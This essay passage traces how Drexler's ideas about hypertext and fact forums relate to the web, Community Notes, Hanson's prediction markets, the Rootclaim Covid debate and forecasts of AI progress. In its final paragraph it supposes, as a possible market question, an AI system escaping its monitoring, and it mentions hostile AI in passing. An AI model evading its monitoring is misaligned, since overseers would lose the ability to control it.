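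Drexler wrongly expected that most readers would rather find things by pointing at links than by typing key words. In *Are We Smarter Yet?* (2006), a former Xanadu developer admits persuading colleagues that search engines were impossible, because a company running one would need disk space in proportion to everyone else's combined. Search now partly replaces two-way links, since anyone can look up a claim together with the word "criticism". But a reader has to be suspicious already to do that, and Drexler wanted objections to reach readers who weren't.

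The cheap, fast system that arrived lacked most of the features his argument relied on:

| The design in Drexler's chapter | The web |
|---|---|
| Links join any part of one document to any part of another. | Most links lead to a whole page. |
| Readers can follow a link from either end. | Readers can follow it only forwards. |
| Anyone can attach a comment to any text. | The site's owner decides whether to allow comments. |
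| The system keeps every published version. | Most sites overwrite the old version. |
| Authors earn a royalty from each reading. | Most sites live on advertising or subscriptions. |
| Readers choose filters based on recommendations. | Search engines and social networks do most of the ranking. |

Nelson (1999), in *Xanalogical Structure, Needed Now More than Ever*, calls the web "what we were trying to prevent". He objects most to one-way links that break. But one-way links also made the web easy to build, because anyone could put up a page and link to anything without help from the site at the other end. Two-way links need either a shared record or the cooperation of both sites.

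Gwern doubts that the missing features were worth much. When he saw a Xanadu demonstration running on an old computer, he found the screen unreadable, with lines criss-crossing between the text and its commentary. He argues that hardly any writing needs line-by-line commentary, and that spammers on an open network abuse every convenience, including the two-way links that some blogs tried. The objection about commentary applies to most text but hardly to Drexler's case, because a safety argument for a dangerous machine is one of the few documents that deserve such close commentary. The spam objection is harder to answer, because Drexler's storage fee would have deterred some spam but would also have ruled out the free publishing that made the web grow.

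### Comments on other people's pages

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, later tried to add the missing links with CritLink, a program written by Ka-Ping Yee. When a reader typed crit.org in front of a web address, an intermediate server fetched the page, looked up any comments in its own database and marked them on the text with small coloured triangles. Users could comment, ask a question, offer support or raise an issue, but they could not delete their posts.

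*Foresight web enhancement*, a talk Jones gave in 2000, describes two uses of CritLink. A team marked up drafts of a policy paper on nanotechnology until everyone could agree on the text, and Foresight's supporters disputed an article on nanotechnology in *Scientific American*. CritLink worked well for single documents with a small group of readers. But when half a dozen people commented on one paragraph, the triangles marking their comments stretched across the screen and made it hard to find anything. When a later search failed to find the article on the magazine's website, Jones assumed it had been removed because of the debate, but she had no other evidence.

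*Are We Smarter Yet?* calls CritLink a technical success but a social failure, because too few people kept using it, and attributes this to poor ease of use. A deeper problem was that the triangles appeared only to people who went through Foresight's server. An ordinary reader of *Scientific American* saw none, just as in print, so the criticism mostly reached people who had come looking for it.

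Wikipedia keeps more of the design. It stores the old versions of each article, and readers can list the other Wikipedia pages that link to it. *TPVortex*, a set of posts about wiki software, calls such backlinks a core feature of all wikis. Each article also has a talk page for disputes. But a critic usually changes the article instead of attaching an objection to it. If the change survives, readers get a better text without having to judge the argument. If other editors reverse it, the objection remains in the page history or on the talk page, where few readers look. Drexler wanted rival views laid out side by side, point by point, whereas Wikipedia's editors have to settle on one text.

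### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the nearest thing to Drexler's scheme that has a mass audience. It began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) explains that a note is shown to everyone under the post only if raters with differing views broadly agree that it helps.

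Notes on X improve on Drexler's filters in one respect, because X shows them even to people who don't want to see objections. Drexler let readers choose whose recommendations to trust, so somebody who trusted only supporters of a bad idea might never see the case against it. Miller and colleagues thought two-way links would help students find the best objections to their own school of thought, and the links probably would help students who wanted to find them.

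Notes do change behaviour. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that in randomised tests, users who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or share the posts. It also cites an estimate that misleading posts with notes get about 37 percent fewer reposts than posts that aren't misleading, but this is weaker evidence because the two groups of posts may differ in other ways. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) cites research that found authors are much more likely to delete a post once it is labelled misleading. Drexler predicted that authors would quietly take back their errors, but he imagined them marking the old text as retracted rather than deleting it along with the criticism.

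Speed is the main weakness. Drexler expected critics to dispose of nonsense "almost as soon as it pops into sight". *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes often miss the first and most viral phase of a post's life, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) warns that they may come too late to be decisive. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts and found that 99.4 percent of the posts had drawn a fact-checking reply before anyone created a note. Critics found the errors quickly, but writing a note and getting opposing raters to agree on it can take hours or days.

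That 99.4 percent isn't an estimate of *d*, because the sample contains only posts that volunteers had picked out for a note and so leaves out any misleading post that nobody noticed. *d* may be lower for difficult claims. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites evidence that notes cluster on topics that are easy to check, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* points out that many contributors lack the expertise for complex posts, and *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) argues that raters' dislike of effort threatens the whole programme. A volunteer can take just a minute to expose an old photograph passed off as new, but would need far more time and expertise to judge the safety of a reactor design or of one of Drexler's active shields.

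The filter also makes the absence of a note weaker evidence that a post is sound. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites a figure of about 11.5 percent for the share of proposed notes that are published. Many of the rest are presumably wrong or redundant, so that figure can't be used directly in the formula. But if critics write a correct note on 90 percent of flawed posts and raters let through only half of those notes, the effective *d* is 0.45, and a post without a note is about 65 percent likely to be sound, not 91 percent. X now lets AI bots write notes as well, while human ratings still decide which ones appear. This may increase the number of proposed notes, but it won't help much where rating is the bottleneck.

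### Surveillance and erasure

Drexler himself warned that hypertext could help governments keep track of people, although he thought a system with many machines, writers and editors would probably serve citizens better than rulers. He also feared that governments would regulate electronic publishing as they had regulated broadcasting, and would erase public documents. He compared erasing them to burning books, and insisted that anything published must stay published.

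The first danger was more immediate than he allowed, because a system that pays a royalty for each reading has to record the reading. Xanadu's principles, which Gwern reprints, require the system to identify every user uniquely. Only the parties to a transaction are supposed to be able to audit it, but a government could still demand the records from whoever ran the server. The web left out the royalties, but many sites funded by advertising track their readers anyway.

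Web pages often disappear because the owner moves them, stops paying for the server or deletes an embarrassing post. Drexler's system would have prevented much of this. But a rule that nothing published may ever be erased also protects harmful material such as libel and stolen medical records. Gwern gives the example of Freenet, a decentralised file-storage network that followed several of Xanadu's principles and soon became notorious for child pornography.

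## What did forecasting projects take from these ideas?

The best-documented link between Drexler's two chapters and later forecasting projects is Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University. In 1984 Hanson left graduate school in Chicago, where he had studied physics and philosophy of science, to join a circle of technologists excited by nanotechnology and AI. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a 1995 history he wrote with two programmers, explains that the group's plans for hypertext publishing attracted him most. He liked the idea that a reader could easily find every criticism of a text.

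In 1988, just as Xanadu was getting its funding from Autodesk, Hanson began to doubt that its backers had thought the plan through. He looked for alternatives and proposed idea futures, betting markets on disputed questions in which people would read the odds as the expert consensus. He stayed involved with the group. His curriculum vitae lists him as a consultant to Xanadu from 1988 to 1991, and he wrote his main paper on idea futures as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute.

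### What Hanson took from Drexler

Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) cites Kantrowitz for science courts and *Engines of Creation* for hypertext publishing. It also names Drexler among the friends who most influenced the idea. Hanson's shorter article in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 10* (1990) discusses fact forums by name. It opens with Drexler's complaint that technical disputes turn into combat in the media, and his hope for better facts on which to base decisions about values.

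Hanson called the fact forum "a clever suggestion" but thought it rewarded advocates for avoiding claims that could look silly under cross-examination, rather than for trying to get the truth out. He also thought debates favour articulate people over those with good judgement. He asked who would get to represent each side of a widely argued question, and what would happen if few people were both knowledgeable and impartial. He added that these uncertainties and the cost would give insincere people an excuse to stay away. Mazur's power-line experts had already stayed away, although they seem to have been sincere.

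Drexler's influence is clearer on the problem than on the solution. Other people had also thought of betting on science, so someone would probably have proposed markets in scientific claims even if he had never written about fact forums. Hanson quotes a challenge from about 1651, in which chemical physicians offered to divide several hundred patients with the established doctors by lot, count the funerals on each side and pay 300 florins to the winner. In *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that he learned only years later that the economist Edward Leamer had published a similar scheme in the same year as Drexler's book.

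### How a price becomes a probability

A market on the waste dump with the leukemia cluster would start with a precise claim, such as that tests finished by the end of next year will find chemicals from the dump in at least one household well. A bank sells pairs of coupons for $1 a pair. One coupon in each pair pays $1 if judges later find the claim true, and the other pays $1 if they find it false. The bank takes no risk because it pays out on exactly one coupon in each pair.

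If the "true" coupon trades at 20 cents, a hydrologist who thinks the claim has a 35 percent chance of being true expects to gain 15 cents by buying one, because she would make 80 cents if it is true and lose 20 cents if it is false (0.35 × 80 − 0.65 × 20 = 15). Her buying pushes up the price, and she has a reason to keep buying until it reaches 35 cents. Anyone who thinks she is wrong can sell to her and expect a profit too. The town council can read the price as a probability at any time.

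The hydrologist needs someone to trade with, but few people may care about one dump. A sponsor can fund an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. Hanson's 1992 article *Idea Futures* gives a formula for the price, 1 / (1 + eⁱᐟᵏ), where *i* is the number of coupons the program has bought minus the number it has sold, starting from a price of 50 cents. A larger *k* makes the price move more slowly. If *k* is 100, the hydrologist has to buy about 77 coupons to raise the price from 20 cents to 35. They cost her about $21, or 27 cents each on average, and she expects a profit of about $6. The sponsor bears the expected loss and in return learns what she thinks. In a reply to critics, Hanson (1995) calls the sponsor's money an "information prize".

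A six-dollar subsidy won't pay for testing a well, but a larger one might. Hanson imagines a foundation that spends millions on markets about the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. In his example, a laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment, keeps the result secret while it places its bets, then publishes and sells its coupons for a $400,000 gain once the price has moved. The foundation never has to choose a researcher or a method. But the laboratory profits by temporarily hiding its evidence, whereas advocates in a fact forum have to show each other their evidence.

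The two institutions also differ in what they publish, since a forum gives the arguments behind its statements and a market gives only a price. If the price for the dump jumps from 20 cents to 35, the council can't tell whether somebody has a better model of the groundwater or has just heard a rumour. But the price does give the council odds, which a list of "unknown" statements leaves out. A market also makes silence less useful as a tactic. An expert who thinks a claim is absurd can refuse a hearing, but if he refuses to bet, the other side's price stands.

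When Hanson's scheme became a web game, two electronic artists complained that it reduced everything to dollars, as he reports in *Reply to Henry See's and Michael Century's Criticisms of Idea Futures*. His 1992 article partly answers the complaint by suggesting that people link evidence and arguments to each claim in an advanced publishing system, much like Drexler's hypertext. Hanson also left room for fact forums, whose findings traders could use. However, a market doesn't require even the best-informed trader to explain her reasoning.

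### Hanson's case against himself

Most of the 1990 paper consists of more than thirty objections and Hanson's replies. Several concern the judges, whom a betting market needs just as a forum needs a panel. Hanson would let traders choose which judges would settle their bets, and he would delay judging until the answer was obvious enough to make cheating difficult. Traders who still held coupons when the judges were called in would pay a fee out of them, so most would sell beforehand. He expected opinion on most factual questions to converge eventually, but admitted that historians hadn't checked how often old controversies were settled.

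A careful judgement may cost more than a small market can pay. Hanson proposes an "audit lottery" to solve this. Suppose traders have staked $10, the judges may take at most 10 percent, and they charge $5. The market bets the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, 10 percent of the $50 covers the fee. If it loses, every coupon becomes worthless and nobody needs a judge. This keeps the average payoff fair, but it would be hard to sell to the public. With $10,000 at stake, a $1 million inquiry and the same 10 percent limit, a trader who was right would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being paid.

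Questions that take decades to settle are harder still. If the hydrologist's coupon stays at 20 cents until judges rule on it, she expects a gain of 75 percent. That is an excellent return over one year, but over 30 years it is only about 1.9 percent a year. Hanson would invest the stakes in stocks or bonds so that traders also earned the ordinary return, and he points out that people buy 40-year bonds without planning to hold them for 40 years. He concedes that traders have less reason to correct a mistaken price when the answer is decades away. He suggests linking distant questions to nearer ones, which works only if somebody knows which near events bear on the distant one.

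Hanson responds to the worry that rich people would buy the odds they wanted by telling a story about a food company that wants to hide evidence that peanut butter is deadly. If the company bets against the evidence, it offers free money to anyone who knows better, including its own employees. This is a good reason to expect a false price to collapse eventually. But Hanson's 1992 article contains another invented story, in which a university embarrassed by a student's theory uses its overhead funds to push the odds from 15 percent to 2 percent. A senator who had been asking why nobody was testing the theory then drops the matter. Speculators do arrive, and the student turns out to be right, but the first experiment starts three years after the senator took an interest. A policymaker with a deadline could easily be misled in the meantime.

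Betting also works poorly when the winners could not enjoy their winnings. Hanson thought few people would bet that nuclear war would destroy most of civilisation, or that technology would soon make everyone too rich to care about money. The price of such a claim would stay low however likely it was. This seriously limits the use of betting for Drexler's purposes, since runaway replicators and hostile AI systems are disasters of the same kind.

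Hanson's evidence that betting would find neglected experts was thin. He described Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who bet on the weather at odds based on official forecasts. Corbyn placed 25 bets a month for six months and won 80 percent of them. Hanson put the probability of doing this by luck between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10²⁰, depending on how independent the bets were. That range is far too wide to justify his suggestion that British agricultural policy should use the bookmaker's odds instead of the weather service's predictions.

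### From a wall at Xanadu to the intelligence agencies

Hanson first tried the idea with the people who had inspired it. He recalls in Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* that he set up a market at Xanadu after two chemists announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Employees and consultants could bet on whether a device smaller than a litre would produce more than a watt of surplus power by the start of 1991. A paper market maker hung on the common room wall, and 18 people took part. The price fell slowly to 7 percent by May 1990.

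In a second market, which replaced it, traders bet on whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. It opened at about 70 percent and ran until Autodesk withdrew in 1992, which explains why accounts give different dates for the Xanadu market. Deng died before Xanadu delivered the product. Xanadu's manager, Marc Stiegler, had wanted the market to draw attention to the risk of late delivery. Hanson knew of no earlier market that existed mainly because people who weren't trading wanted to use the price.

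One wrong forecast at 70 percent proves little, since events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. The choice of traders was a more obvious weakness. A former employee commented below the post that insiders watched the software's progress but could see little of what was happening at Autodesk, and that everyone active in the market was a software developer. Betting gave them a reason to be honest about what they knew, but it couldn't give them information that none of them had. Everyone's stakes were also public, which may have discouraged people from betting against their colleagues.

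In 1994 a discussion group that met in a bar at the University of Calgary read Hanson's 1992 article and built a play-money version of his idea on the web, first called Idea Futures and later the Foresight Exchange. It had about 30 users within a month of its public test in September 1994 and more than 600 by the following April. Hanson's web page *Idea Futures* later reported over 1,500 players and 200 questions, and he thought the odds were often too optimistic. A department head at the research council where the programmers worked called the game "a cheap way to get the opinions of 600 people". Hanson had argued in his 1990 paper that a market is not an opinion poll, because people who bet carelessly lose their influence, but they lose much less when they bet with play money.

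American gambling law kept Hanson from using real money. In 1990 he thought that only Britain allowed public bets on science. The American restrictions have since loosened, and Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, now takes real-money bets on many kinds of events.

The US government had funded forecasting projects earlier. According to the Foresight Institute's *Robin D Hanson*, Hanson was a principal architect of the Policy Analysis Market, DAGGRE and SciCast. The military research agency DARPA funded the first from 2001 to 2003, and its intelligence counterpart IARPA funded the other two from 2010 to 2015. Traders in the Policy Analysis Market would have bet on political and military developments in the Middle East, but the Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003 after senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. SciCast forecast innovations in science and technology, a subject closer to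 the questions in Drexler's book.

These projects were combinatorial, so people could bet on how one event depended on another. A trader might bet that an accident will happen if a company builds a certain reactor, and get her money back if the company doesn't build it. The prices of these bets could help someone compare policies, but they are hard to keep consistent because there are so many possible combinations of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion.

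Hanson later used the same kind of bet in futarchy, his proposed system of government. The abstract in *Idea Futures Publications* reads, "Democracy would say what we want, while speculators would say how to get it." Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and markets would estimate which policies would raise it. Futarchy keeps Drexler's division between facts and values but gives the factual side much more power, because the market's estimate would largely decide the policy, whereas a fact forum makes no recommendations.

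### The Rootclaim debate

The argument over the origin of Covid-19 led to something closer to a fact forum. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, uses probability calculations to judge disputed questions, and it had concluded that the virus most likely came from a laboratory. The company offered to defend its conclusions for money. Peter Miller, who was not a virologist, accepted, and each side put up $100,000. Miller argued that the virus had passed to people from animals at a market in Wuhan.

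The format resembled the one Kantrowitz had proposed. The two sides agreed on two judges from outside the dispute, Will Van Treuren, who had trained in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician. They argued for about 15 hours over three publicly available video sessions, covering the early cases, the genetics of the virus and the overall weighing of the evidence. In February 2024 both judges decided for Miller and explained their reasons in writing.

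Rootclaim paid but did not change its conclusion. It argued that the judges had handled the probabilities badly and that long live sessions were a poor way to examine such complicated evidence. The second complaint resembles Hanson's worry that debates reward articulate people, and Drexler had allowed for a forum conducted entirely in writing. Still, Rootclaim had agreed to the rules and the judges in advance, and its complaints about the format carry less weight than they would have before it lost.

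The Rootclaim debate's resemblance to a fact forum doesn't show that Wilf took anything from Drexler or Kantrowitz. A referee in a fact forum looks for statements that both sides can accept, but the debate had to produce a winner, so an advocate who conceded a point risked $100,000. A list of agreed facts about the early cases might have been more useful to other people than the verdict.

Mazur had found that the side winning a policy fight stays away from hearings, but here both sides took part because money was at stake. However, an enthusiastic amateur argued for an animal origin, rather than the virologists who had published the case for it. The virologists had no obvious reason to risk their savings or their time.

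The money also rewarded debaters for persuading the two judges, whereas Hanson wanted it to reward being right. Van Treuren and Stansifer ruled on the evidence the debaters had just shown them, while judges in idea futures rule after new evidence has made the answer clear. An even bet also conveys little about confidence, since it shows only that each side thought it had a better than 50 percent chance of persuading the judges.

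### Eighteen months of forecasts about AI

Drexler wanted better institutions mainly because he expected dangerous technologies to arrive quickly. AI now offers a test of how well people foresee one such technology, though there is no documented influence from Drexler on most of the forecasters involved. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research identified "superforecasters", the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces that work to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock and Hanson both co-wrote a 2008 article in *Science* on the promise of prediction markets, two decades after each had started work.

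*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress, predicting that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

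The result counts against judging a claim by who pays the speaker, a habit Drexler complained about. Company leaders had the most to gain from high expectations, but a listener who dismissed them for that reason would have done worse than one who believed them. Todd suggests that listeners would have done well to assume the leaders' six-month predictions would take between six and 18 months to come true. The result also suggests that a good general record doesn't make up for not knowing the subject, which supports Drexler's preference for panelists from neighbouring fields over a jury of outsiders.

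Eighteen months is a short test, however, and its forecasts are correlated. If AI moves unusually fast for a year and a half, everyone who expected slow progress will be wrong on almost every question. Forecasters can also overestimate progress. The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by project members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75 percent. The figure depends on how they combine the predictions, since the median for single predictions was already 84 percent in February. They could calculate it because they had written specific, checkable predictions, as both Drexler and Hanson recommended.

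None of these scores tests a betting market, because Todd compared groups of people rather than prices. The scores also mostly concern how fast AI will improve, while Drexler also wanted to know whether people could trust a particular AI system and whether a defence against it would hold. A market could address part of that question through narrower claims, such as that within six months independent testers will find a way for a certain system to escape its monitoring. Somebody would still have to decide which narrow claims matter most for safety. Drexler's procedure gives that job to the advocates when they rank their key facts.
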